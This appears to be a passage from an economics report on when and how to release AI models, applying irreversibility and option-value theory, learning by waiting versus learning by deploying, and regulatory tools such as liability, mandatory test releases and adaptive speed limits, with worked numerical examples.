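A developer also cannot infer the effect of future learning from the amount of uncertainty it faces now. Epstein finds no general relationship between the effects of having less uncertainty at the start and those of resolving the same uncertainty earlier. Someone who argues for delay because nobody knows how dangerous a model is therefore also needs to show a realistic prospect of finding out, since the irreversibility effect requires one.

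The effect may hold more often than the savings example suggests. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher's *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* concludes that it holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and that Epstein's test also works for some problems in which one period's benefits depend on what happened in another. Their working paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods, but holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. AI release seems to meet that condition. In the example, the news after period one is worth 0.60 to a developer that hosts its model and nothing to one that has published the weights.

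### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Precaution can also be irreversible. If a power company builds equipment to capture its emissions and then learns that climate change will be mild, it cannot get its money back. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses how this affects a society that expects to learn. Such a society may want to emit less than it otherwise would, because greenhouse gases stay in the air and do lasting damage. It may also want to invest less in pollution control, because that spending could be wasted. Both choices keep options open, but they have opposite effects on the climate.

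For an AI developer, unrecallable weights correspond to the gases, and spending on safeguards corresponds to the control equipment. A filter that engineers spent months building against a threat that never appears has no resale value. The prospect of learning can therefore be a reason both to release less and to build fewer safeguards. A developer can do both by giving a lightly protected model to a few partners, as in the safeguard example, where the partner tier needed only 20 units in advance. If it has already decided to release widely, it has to weigh the irreversibility of the release against the irreversibility of spending on safeguards.

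Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming, with the lasting stock of gas as the only irreversibility, meets neither of Epstein's sufficient conditions. His theorem therefore does not determine whether the prospect of better climate science justifies deeper or smaller immediate cuts in emissions. Several economists had argued from the 1974 papers that it justified deeper ones. Ulph and Ulph derived an alternative condition under which the irreversibility effect does hold. But in the working-paper version, they also added learning to an existing empirical model of warming, and for most parameter values the prospect of better information justified smaller cuts now.

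Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, suggest why emissions that last for a century can fail to produce an irreversibility effect. Irreversibility limits a society's later choices only if the society would want to push emissions below zero by removing gas already in the air. They thought this unlikely. After bad news, a society would more probably cut its new emissions sharply, which it is still free to do.

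In this respect, open weights look more like Arrow and Fisher's wild land than like a tonne of carbon dioxide. A developer that learns its published model is dangerous would want to withdraw it immediately, and publishing nothing further does little about the copies already out. The limit therefore affects the developer's choices as soon as it gets bad news. Hosted access is closer to the climate case. The developer can't take back exploits users already have, but it can reduce total harm by restricting what the model does from then on.

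Narain and Fisher included both irreversibilities in a single model of greenhouse gases, in which society cannot recover its investment in abatement, part of the gas never breaks down, and a catastrophe is possible. In a similar model of AI release, the balance between the two would probably depend on how much the safeguards cost and how likely the AI model is to be harmful.

### Prudence and risk aversion

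The calculations for the release example assume risk neutrality. Gollier and colleagues dropped that assumption and asked whether economics supports the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version says that governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective prevention. Gollier and colleagues formalized this by comparing two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects to learn more about it. The principle gets some support if the society that expects to learn more should take at least as much care now as the other.

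In their model, people consume an amount c₁ of some product in period one and c₂ in period two, and the product may turn out to be toxic. A fraction δ of what they consumed in period one is still doing damage in period two, and each unit does an unknown amount of damage z. Society maximises:

u(c₁) + E[max E v(c₂ − z(δc₁ + c₂))]

Here u and v measure how much people value consumption in each period. Society chooses c₂ after receiving the signal, so the inner average uses society's updated beliefs. For an AI model, c could stand for how widely people use it, and z for the harm per unit of use.

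At first the model has no irreversibility, so society can choose any c₂. Better information still affects c₁ in two opposing ways. Society can adapt its later consumption to the news, which makes it richer on average, so it worries less about the future and consumes more now. But its later exposure will also vary more, because it will consume heavily after good news and very little after bad news. People who save more when the future is riskier will therefore consume less today.

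The balance depends on two properties of v. *Absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike risk. *Absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. Better information reduces early consumption when prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

P ≥ 2A

For someone with constant relative risk aversion γ and wealth w, absolute risk aversion A is γ/w and absolute prudence P is (γ + 1)/w. The condition P ≥ 2A becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, or γ ≤ 1. At γ = 1, the two forces cancel and information has no effect.

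Economists' estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have returned so much more than bonds. If γ is above 1, then in this model the prospect of scientific progress is a reason to consume *more* of a possibly toxic product today. A risk-averse society may still consume very little whether or not it expects to learn, but the prospect of learning lets it consume somewhat more.

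The rule is necessary and sufficient when the risk is small, when the damage can take only two values, or when v belongs to the HARA family, in which 1/A changes linearly with wealth (constant relative risk aversion is one example). Gollier and colleagues prove that, for any v outside this family, better information should reduce early consumption for some risks and increase it for others. So people's attitudes to risk are not enough to derive the precautionary principle, unless those attitudes are of a rather special kind.

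They then add irreversibility by requiring that c₂ cannot be negative, so society can stop adding to the stock but cannot remove it faster than it decays. If P ≥ 2A and any one of the three conditions above holds, better information still reduces early consumption. In their simulations with γ at 0.5, the best early consumption falls from 10 to 4 as information improves, and to less than 2 with the irreversibility constraint. With γ at 1, information makes no difference until the constraint begins to bind, and then early consumption falls. With γ at 2, the effects of information and the constraint oppose each other, and a little more information slightly lowers early consumption at one point in the simulation and raises it at another.

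Risk neutrality is probably a decent approximation for an AI release whose possible harms are small relative to the wealth of the people who would bear them, so the results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry are a reasonable guide in that case. It is a poor approximation for a model that might cause a catastrophe. There may be excellent reasons to be careful with such a model, but irreversibility and the prospect of learning more later, even together, are not enough to justify caution.

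### The direction of early safeguarding

Safeguards are most like another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm can order equipment now at a low price, or later at a higher price when it knows more about its market. It cannot cancel an order. The more it expects to learn, the less it should order now.

The safeguard example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each unit costs 1 before release and 2 afterwards, and each missing unit that is needed causes 20 in harm. A developer that hosts its model and will never learn how many units it needs has no reason to buy late, so it builds 95 at the start. If it will learn the need in time to add what is missing, it builds only 50, so the prospect of learning cuts its early safeguards by nearly half. If it publishes the weights instead, it cannot add units to downloaded copies, so what it learns later is no help and it should still build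 95. The case for heavy safeguards before an open release therefore rests on the loss of recourse, and it would be just as strong if nobody expected to learn anything.

This reasoning applies to safeguards that do the same job as a later fix, such as an extra filter, but not to those that make later fixes possible. In the two-period example, a hosting developer expects a payoff of 1.10 if it can withdraw its model and 0.50 if it can't, so the ability to withdraw is worth 0.60. If the developer learned nothing after release, that ability would be worth nothing, because the developer would not withdraw at a 15% chance of harm. If it notices harm with probability d, the ability is worth 0.60d. Better learning therefore makes usage logs, shutdown plans and fallback arrangements for customers more valuable.

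Epstein's model of a firm that orders machines early and hires workers later shows a similar split. Better information about prices reduces the early order for machines when workers can easily replace them, but can increase the order when workers can't. A developer that expects to learn a lot should probably move some of its early spending from prevention to the means of correction, provided that it keeps the model where it can still make corrections.

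How much to move depends on how likely the developer is to notice harm in time, how much worse a late fix is than an early one, and what users lose during a delay. The theorems do not specify these quantities, so with the example's 42% detection threshold, two developers who agree on every theorem could still disagree about whether to wait.

These results also assume that the decision maker has sensible beliefs. In *Institutional Design for Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model decision makers with biased beliefs who may push the stock of past actions over an unknown tipping point, beyond which an irreversible catastrophe becomes more likely. They find that caps on early actions can make society better off by limiting these decision makers' discretion. In the release example, suppose a developer can only publish or wait, and believes that the chance of harm is 10% when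 it is really 25%. It would publish at once, because it expects a value of 1.00 from publishing and 0.90 from waiting. The true expected values are −0.50 for publishing and 0.75 for waiting, so a rule that forced it to wait would raise the expected value by 1.25.

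## Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

The two-period release example assumed that the developer learns after period one whether its model is harmful, even if nobody has used it. Economists who model AI adoption disagree about this assumption and therefore give opposite advice. Under *learning by waiting*, society learns about harms over time whether or not it releases the technology, so it can hold back an irreversible technology until it knows more. Under *learning by deploying*, harms show up only in use, and faster with wider use, so delaying release also delays learning about them.

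### When time brings the news

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a probability μ of eventually causing a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ per year. Sectors that use the new technology then want to switch back, but each has a probability η of being unable to and suffering damage from then on. One of their examples is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models once they are in use, even if they clearly harm learning.

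Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It falls at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widespread.

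Let N and O be a sector's current output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O their growth rates, and r the discount rate. Let h be the damage in a stuck sector as a multiple of N, and suppose that h is at least 1, so damage is at least as large as output. In the version of the model where the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when:

N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

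The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, η is the chance of then being stuck, and the bracket is the present value of everything a stuck sector loses. If sectors could always switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better. The case for delay in this model therefore comes entirely from irreversibility. The model leaves out any harm that people suffer before a sector switches back, because switching is immediate and free.

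Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in h. Those with little to lose switch early, and the others wait until μ is lower. Adoption typically speeds up over time (its path is *convex*), even though beliefs eventually change more and more slowly. The damage society can tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ, so it about doubles when the chance of disaster halves. A fall from 4% to 2% therefore lets more sectors adopt than a fall from 20% to 18%. This acceleration depends on sectors differing in how much damage they risk. The 2023 draft of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that if they differ in how much they gain instead, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

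In the numerical example, damage ranges from one to five times output, half of the adopting sectors get stuck, the discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. The rule then gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted:

| Years without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
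| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts slightly ahead, because it soon becomes much better than the old one, but it falls behind after about 22 years. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector stuck with a fast-growing technology suffers more every year. The present value of that net damage is about 71 times its current level at 2.6% growth, and 500 times at 3.8%. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

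This result is interesting but fragile. In the 2023 draft's version with constant damage, faster growth speeds up adoption. In the published version, it also does so among sectors whose damage is smaller than their output. The multiple of 500 arises because 3.8% is very close to the 4% discount rate. For AI, the assumption that damage grows with capability seems fair for cyberattacks, but less so for harms such as students copying their homework.

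The timescale of 40 to 60 years depends just as heavily on guesses. If a disaster would take two years on average to appear, rather than 20, the slower-growing technology should reach every sector after about 12 years instead of 43. If one sector in ten would get stuck, rather than half, it should take about 22 years. The model is therefore a weak basis for waiting decades, but a developer can use its order of release, which starts with the uses that would do the least damage if they couldn't be withdrawn. Firms that bear only part of the damage would move faster than the model recommends, and speed limits and approval rules could slow them down.

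### When only use brings the news

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) drops the assumption that news about harms arrives by itself and finds that learning then generally favours faster adoption. In the model, a planner chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods, from x = 0 (none) to x = 1 (full adoption). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the AI is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d > b. The planner values the second period at δ times the first.

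If the AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of period one with probability x₁. Adoption at 30% of full scale therefore has a 30% chance of exposing the harm, and with no adoption the planner learns nothing. There are no false alarms, and if no harm appears the planner's belief falls to:

μ(1 − x₁)/(1 − μx₁)

Suppose first that the planner can reverse adoption. Full adoption in period one is worth b − μd on average, and it reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful. The planner then continues only if it is harmless, which adds δ(1 − μ)b. The total is positive or zero when:

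μ ≤ (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

With b = 1 and d = 5, as in the earlier release example, and δ = 0.9, this threshold is 32.2%. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if μ were at most b/d, or 20%. When μ is between these two figures, the planner should adopt in order to learn, despite an expected loss in period one. At μ = 30%, the expected loss in the first period is 0.50 and the expected gain in the second is 0.63.

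For this planner, a trial below about 42% of full adoption is a pure loss, because finding no harm at that scale isn't reassuring enough to justify continuing. Beyond that point, each further unit of adoption adds more benefit than loss, and the best choice is full adoption.

A planner who puts the chance of harm below 20% would adopt fully with or without learning. So in this example, Gans's argument for acceleration changes the decision only for planners who put that chance between 20% and 32%.

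If the planner can't reverse adoption, x₂ must be at least x₁. Provided that the planner adopts fully in period two after seeing no harm, the expected value of the whole plan is:

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)

The first part is what the planner would get without learning. The second is the gain from learning, which is the probability of discovering harm, μx₁, multiplied by the share not yet adopted, 1 − x₁, and by the net damage avoided per unit. This gain is zero with no adoption, because the planner can't discover harm, and with full adoption, because there is nothing left to hold back. It is greatest when x₁ = 1/2.

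The best choice is half, plus an adjustment for whether adoption is worthwhile on average:

x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b))

The optimal initial adoption reaches 100% when μ ≤ b/((1 + δ)d − δb), a threshold of 11.6% in the example. At μ = 15%, the planner should adopt 73% at first. That plan is worth 0.51, compared with 0.475 for adopting everything at once, so the gain from caution is fairly small.

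A planner who puts the chance of harm, μ, above 20% and would otherwise reject the AI may still want to run a pilot. At μ = 22%, the best pilot has a scale of 44% and loses 0.04 on average in period one. If it reveals harm, the planner must keep that 44% but adopts no more. If it doesn't, the planner's estimate of μ drops to about 14% and full adoption becomes worthwhile. The whole plan is worth about 0.06, slightly better than never adopting. The best pilot shrinks to 41% as μ rises to about 23%, and beyond that point the planner should adopt nothing. The best scale drops suddenly from 41% to zero because a very small pilot would leave the planner too doubtful to go further.

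These formulas follow from the payoffs. Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the first threshold's denominator, which would raise the threshold from 32% to 46%, but full adoption at 46% has a clearly negative expected value. The draft also extends the range for irreversible pilots to about 27%, but never adopting is better from 23% onwards.

The table compares how much the planner should adopt in period one. The last column assumes that waiting one period reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful.

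| Chance of harm | No learning | Reversible, learning by deploying | Irreversible, learning by deploying | Irreversible, learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 15% | All | All | 73% | None yet |
| 22% | None | All | 44% | None yet |
| 30% | None | All | None | None yet |
| 40% | None | None | None | None yet |

### A mixture of the two

Neither pure case describes AI very well. Developers learn something from laboratory tests and something from users, and they also learn from each other's releases. We can put both kinds of learning into Gans's irreversible case. Let w be the chance that a harmful model is exposed during period one even if the planner adopts nothing, and suppose that use can expose it independently as before. The best first-period adoption becomes:

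x₁ = [1 − 2w + (b − μd)/(δμ(d − b))]/[2(1 − w)]

At μ = 15%, this is 73% when w is zero, 62% when w is 30% and 46% when w is 50%. Once w reaches 73%, the planner should wait. The two models therefore lead to opposite advice because they are at opposite ends of a single scale, and where a particular harm falls on that scale is an empirical question.

I expect w to be higher for one developer than for society as a whole. If a rival has already released a similar model, a developer can keep its own in-house and watch what happens, but if every developer waits, there is no release to learn from. Gans makes the same point about countries. Each can learn from AI adoption elsewhere, so together they are likely to produce too little of this information. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is therefore easier to defend for a single release than for the whole economy, which is what they apply it to.

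Safeguards affect how much a developer needs to learn. Suppose safeguards cut the damage d from 5 to 4 in the example with μ = 15% and learning only by deploying. If the release is irreversible, they raise the value of the best plan by about 0.25, from 0.51 to 0.76, and the best first release from 73% to 99%. If the developer can withdraw the model, safeguards add only 0.15, because the developer will suffer the damage for at most one period. Gans concludes that mitigation and learning by deploying are substitutes when adoption is reversible, because a planner who has already reduced the harm gains less from discovering it early.

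### Information that depends on the decision

Operations researchers ran into the same difficulty with gas fields. Goel and Grossmann (2005) explain in *A Lagrangean Duality based Branch and Bound for Solving Linear Stochastic Programs* that a company learns how much gas a field holds only after it installs a platform there. They call this uncertainty *endogenous* because the planner's decisions determine when it resolves. Demand is *exogenous* because the company will learn next year's demand next year, whatever it does. Hellemo, Tomasgard and Barton (2018) note in *Decision-dependent probabilities in stochastic programs with recourse* that recourse models usually assume exogenous uncertainty, as the safeguard example did.

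Goel and Grossmann's solution is to change the nonanticipativity requirement, which stops a planner from using facts she has not yet observed. In the standard program, the modeller knows in advance when the planner will be able to tell any two scenarios apart. In theirs, it depends on what the planner has done. For scenarios s and s′, let D(s, s′) be the set of endogenous facts on which they differ, and let rᵢ(τ) be 1 if the planner's decision in period τ reveals fact i, and 0 otherwise. If the scenarios have also looked the same in every exogenous respect so far, the correction y at the end of period t must satisfy:

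yₜ(s) = yₜ(s′) whenever rᵢ(τ) = 0 for every i in D(s, s′) and every τ ≤ t

Suppose a developer doesn't know how severe the misuse of its model or the model's own misbehaviour will be. If each can be mild or severe, there are four scenarios. Suppose also that internal use reveals the severity of the misbehaviour, but only public access reveals the severity of the misuse. After a period of internal use, the developer can plan differently for mild and severe misbehaviour. However long it waits, it can't do the same for misuse until it hosts the model publicly. It can then tell all four scenarios apart.

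When what the developer learns depends on how it releases the model, the value of that information becomes part of the first-stage decision. The standard program omits a benefit of hosted release, which is that the developer can choose a different later correction for each scenario. It also omits a limit of internal testing, since more testing may never reveal the fact that matters.

Learning by deploying requires a much larger calculation than learning by waiting, since the planner has to compare scenarios in pairs. In one of Goel and Grossmann's test problems, a factory learns the cost of making each of seven sizes of a product only when it first makes that size. With just 64 scenarios, the problem has 181,939 constraints. After nearly four hours on a 2005 desktop computer, their method had found a solution within 0.04% of the best possible. Methods have since improved, and *The L-Shaped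 Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) reports good results on large production-planning problems.

An AI model also differs from a gas field in a more basic way, because releasing the model can change what the developer wants to measure. Users find jailbreaks and share them, and criminals build tools around whatever they can get. *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019) points out that in Goel and Grossmann's work on oil wells, the timing of drilling reveals how much oil is recoverable but doesn't affect the amount. *Probing-Enhanced Stochastic Programming* (2024) separates decisions that affect when facts become known from those that affect how probable they are. An AI release does both, so a developer who treats a public launch purely as an experiment will underestimate the harm it can do.

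The same paper allows a planner to "probe" an uncertain quantity and get only partial information about it. This is closer to a month-long pilot with selected partners, which doesn't reveal how severe misuse will be but may rule out some possibilities.

### Which harms show up in which way

Learning by deploying works best for common misuse, such as writing scam messages. It also needs less deployment than Gans's model implies, because the chance of noticing a common problem rises steeply at first and then levels off. If that chance is 1 − e^(−20x₁) instead of x₁, a release at a tenth of full scale reveals the harm 86% of the time. With an irreversible release and μ = 15%, the best first step is then 17% rather than 73%, and it is worth 0.70 rather than 0.51. A pilot is worth running even if the developer puts the chance of harm as high as 45%. Gans's 2024 commentary recommends "small-scale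 experiments" while damage is still easy to limit. That advice fits common harms better than it fits his formula, under which any irreversible pilot worth running covers at least about 41% of full scale in this example.

For misuse, though, the scale x₁ has to count likely misusers rather than all users, and a partner programme may include none of them.

Some harms appear only after people have used a system for a long time. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who become more productive as soon as they use AI but may build their own skills more slowly. A three-month trial that measured output would look like a success, however many people took part. Gans gives similar examples. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless at first and change people's behaviour only later, and AI may demotivate students in the short run but give them better ways to learn in the long run. Laboratory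 tests can measure the direct effect of such a system, but not how people adapt once everyone has it. The only way to find out is to let a limited group use it for a long time and compare them with a similar group that doesn't have it. Faster adoption doesn't help much, and it could leave society dependent on the system before the evidence comes in.

Testing before release works best when what is tested behaves the same way in use as in the laboratory. Gans gives drugs, medical treatments and building codes as examples. Some AI hazards are similar, such as a model's ability to find flaws in a given piece of software, but others depend on how millions of people respond. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without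 real deployment.

Neither waiting nor deploying teaches much on its own about rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and that if it is, full-scale use would cause one every ten years on average. A year of full-scale use without a catastrophe lowers the 15% only to 13.8%. Three months at a tenth of that scale lowers it to 14.97%. An uneventful pilot is almost no evidence of safety, and a pilot that did reveal the danger would do so by causing the catastrophe. Waiting helps only if someone uses the time to study the danger directly, by looking for warning signs such as near misses or testing for the abilities a catastrophe would require.

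Misuse of open weights may be common, but the developer has no usage logs and may never hear of it. Gans's model assumes that full adoption always exposes a harmful AI. Suppose instead that full adoption exposes it with probability θ, and that smaller releases have a proportionally smaller chance. In the irreversible case with μ = 15%, the developer should hold something back only if θ is above 46%. At μ = 22%, a pilot is worth running only if θ is above 68%. If a developer would rarely find out about misuse, the chance to learn from a partial release shouldn't affect its decision, and it should publish everything or nothing depending on what it already believes.

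Learning by deploying can thus be a good argument for wide hosted access, but it is a poor one for publishing weights early. A developer can host the model first and publish it later, as in the two-period example, but this works fully only if hosted use reveals everything that open use would. Some people will misuse a model only after they have removed its safeguards, so a hosting developer could watch its logs for years without seeing that misuse.

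## What developers choose and how rules could correct it

The calculations so far add up everyone's costs and benefits, but a developer decides based on its own. In the safeguard example, the recourse cost q includes harm to other people. Suppose the developer pays only 1.5 for each missing unit, whether it hosts the model (where the true q is 2) or publishes the weights (where it is 20). In both cases it will build 33 units and expect a total cost to itself of about 67. The true expected cost is 78 for hosted access, close to the minimum of 75, but 478 for open weights, where the minimum is 97.5. The developer would therefore be indifferent between two releases whose expected costs to society differ by 400.

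### Unpaid harm, optimism and rivals

The same gap affects timing. In the two-period release example, with a benefit of 1 per period and a 15% chance of harm of 5, a developer that collects all of the benefit but bears half of the harm values immediate publication at 1.25 and waiting at 0.85. It therefore prefers to publish immediately, although waiting is better for society. If the developer hosted the model instead, it would still withdraw it after bad news, because continuing would bring it a benefit of 1 and a harm of 2.5. But a developer that bears less than a fifth of the harm would keep running a model it knows to be harmful, so being able to withdraw the model would not reduce the harm.

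An optimistic developer that bears all of the harm but puts the chance of harm at 5% also prefers publishing (1.50) to waiting (0.95). Once it learns that the model is harmful, though, it wants to withdraw it as much as anyone does. Optimism therefore mainly distorts the first-stage decision, while harm that falls on others distorts the recourse decision as well.

Rivals give a developer another reason to hurry. If a competitor has probability ρ of taking the whole market while the developer waits, waiting is worth 0.85(1 − ρ) to the developer. When ρ is above 41%, that is less than the 0.50 the developer would get by publishing at once, even if it bears all the harm its own model does.

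Some private incentives discourage early release. A company that publishes weights can't charge most of the people who benefit from them, so it may publish too little. The models below mostly assume that developers are too eager, so advice based on them would be wrong for a developer that is too cautious.

### How large a test release should be

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer that is optimistic and bears only part of the harm. In period one, the developer tests its AI model by releasing it to μ₁ people out of a population of N. The test produces public information about the harm with probability (μ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number of test users that makes information certain and α is between 0 and 1. A smaller α makes a small test more likely to produce information. In period two, the developer releases the AI model to everyone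 or withdraws it. If the test produced no information, beliefs don't change, whereas in Gans's model the absence of bad news is mildly reassuring.

If an extra user brings a positive net benefit on average, the best plan is to skip the test and release the model to everyone. A test matters when the average is negative but good results could make it positive. Let B₁ be the expected net benefit from one user in period one. Let B₂ be the same quantity for period two, re-estimated after an informative test. If period two has a weight of β and period one a weight of 1 − β, the *information benefit-cost ratio* is:

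Λ = β/(1 − β) × E[max(B₂, 0)]/(−B₁)

The top of the fraction is the average gain per person if the model goes ahead only after good results. The bottom is the net harm from adding one more test user today. In units of that harm, a test on μ₁ people costs μ₁ and has an expected gain of (μ₁/κ)^α × ΛN. The best size is therefore:

μ₁ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

If this comes to more than κ, the best size is κ, because a larger test adds no information.

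If α = 0.5 and N/κ = 10, a test on a tenth of the population is certain to be informative. With a Λ of 0.1 for society, the best test covers 2.5% of the population and produces information half the time. A developer with a Λ of 0.2 would test on 10%. Suppose the two periods have equal weight and the model is equally likely to be harmless or to do 12 times as much harm as good. The two values of Λ could then differ because the developer bears only 7 of the 12 units of harm, or because it bears all 12 but estimates the chance of harm at 35% instead of 50%.

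The developer's test is certain to be informative, but its extra users also do harm. At 10% of the population, that harm exactly cancels the expected gain from the information, so society would do as well by never releasing the model.

The disagreement matters less when harms show up quickly. With α = 0.1, society would test on 0.8% of the population and the developer on 1.7%. Society would lose only about 4% of the test's value by letting the developer choose.

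If people will pay for a model, a developer that bears none of the harm to outsiders has no reason to test it and releases it to everyone immediately. Real developers sometimes hold back, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of the kind of limited release they mean.

### Why liability falls short

Economists usually propose charging the developer for the damage that others suffer. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works perfectly if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, because the developer then expects to pay exactly what others expect to lose.

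Full liability fails if the developer is more optimistic than society. Suppose society puts the chance of harm at 25% and the developer puts it at 5%. For each period of use, society expects a benefit of 1 and harm of 1.25. The developer expects to pay damages of only 0.25, so it releases the model in good faith. If society was right, the developer may owe enormous damages, but only after the harm has happened.

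If the regulator knew what the developer believed, it could correct for this by multiplying the charge by five. But at that higher charge, a developer that shared society's estimate of 25% would expect to pay 6.25 and might abandon a worthwhile test. Asking developers for their beliefs wouldn't help, because they would all claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

A tax on each user, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm, works in period two, when the regulator can charge nothing for a model that is worth releasing and take all the revenue from one that isn't. In period one, however, the regulator wants a test of a particular size, and developers respond differently to the same tax. Suppose one developer has a Λ of 0.2 and another has 0.3, and a tax cuts both in half. The first would then test on 2.5% of the population, which is the size society prefers, but the second would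 test on 5.6%. A tax that cut both by two thirds would bring the second developer's test to 2.5% but shrink the first's to 1.1%.

Developers also can't pay for damage beyond their means. When Guerreiro and colleagues limit the charge to a developer's revenue, liability fails even if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer ignores any damage above the limit. Courts may also struggle to trace a harm to a particular model, especially when its weights are open and many people have modified them.

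### Mandatory tests and conditional approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator set the quantity directly. In period one, the regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone. Otherwise it caps the test at the size that is best for society. In period two, it looks at the results and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

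The cap works without any knowledge of the developer's beliefs because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society. Each therefore wants a test at least as large as the cap and runs the largest one allowed. A tax could achieve the same result by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose a different size. The advantage therefore comes from fixing the test size, whatever legal form the rule takes.

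The regulator's beliefs define what counts as best, which is a problem if those beliefs are wrong. In the release example, making a developer wait gains 1.25 if the chance of harm is really 25% and loses 0.10 if it is really 10%. A regulator that can't tell these two kinds of model apart should make both wait if at least about 7% of models are the riskier kind. Mistaken caution would lose more if harm could be discovered only through use.

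The rule also needs a regulator that can count users and enforce a withdrawal, which is feasible with hosted access. For releases that nobody can reverse, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend allowing the release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm and forbidding it otherwise. They reach this by setting β to zero, which removes the second period from the calculation. This drastic way of representing irreversibility leaves out the options of waiting for more information and hosting the model first, either of which can be better than an immediate decision.

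Some of Guerreiro and colleagues' other assumptions suit ordinary harms better than catastrophes. They assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. They also assume that the first few test users are so informative that some testing is worthwhile however dangerous the model is. They note that with a fixed cost of testing, some models would stay untested and unreleased. The same would happen if a single test user could cause harm on a very large scale.

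Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the "regulatory sandbox", in which firms try out products under supervision, in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the idea. These sandboxes provide only limited support for mandatory AI tests. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds little evidence on whether they are good policy, beyond signs that they benefit participating firms. They also typically relax the rules for participants, whereas the model's sandbox stops a developer from releasing more widely.

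### Speed limits

In the test-release model, everyone sees the results, but in practice a developer reads its own usage logs and the regulator may not. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what the developer is learning or how.

In this model, the developer chooses the scale of a technology at each date, and scale can never fall. The developer learns both by deploying and by waiting. Papers by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman treated these two kinds of learning separately. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator, but is more eager to deploy. If society's payoff is v, the developer's is g(v), where g is increasing and convex. This means the developer feels losses less than society does or gains more from success.

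The rule they recommend is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date the regulator sets a maximum scale, charges nothing below it and forbids anything above it. The regulator bases the maximum on how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and updates the limit as it learns more. In the earlier example that mixed the two kinds of learning, with a 15% chance of harm and a 30% chance that time alone exposes it, the limit would be 62% of full adoption in period one. In period two it would rise to 100% if no harm had appeared, and otherwise stay at 62%.

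Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit has the best possible worst case, whatever the developer knows and however eager it is. No rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, because the developer may know nothing extra. The speed limit guarantees at least that much. A developer that goes as fast as the limit allows does exactly what the regulator would have done. One that goes slower must have private news bad enough to slow even an eager developer, so society would want it to go slower too.

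In the release example, society wants to stop once the chance of harm passes 20%. A developer that feels only half of the net loss of 4 stops at 33%. If its private evidence points to 40%, it slows down on its own, and the regulator doesn't need to interfere. If the evidence points to 25%, the developer wants to continue even though society would want it to stop. The regulator can't tell whether the developer's evidence is good or just not bad enough to make it stop, so the regulator relies on the limit.

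The result has a forerunner in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which calls the developer's state of mind in the 25% case "weak optimism". In that model the developer learns only by scaling up, and the best guarantee comes from a fixed entry fee combined with a hard limit on scale. Without the limit, society's losses can be unbounded. Suppose a developer gains 1 per unit of scale if its technology is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful, while society also loses the square of the scale in the harmful case. If news leaves the chance of harm just under a third, the developer will keep expanding as far as it can. Society's expected loss is then about 33 at a scale of 10 and about 3,300 at a scale of 100.

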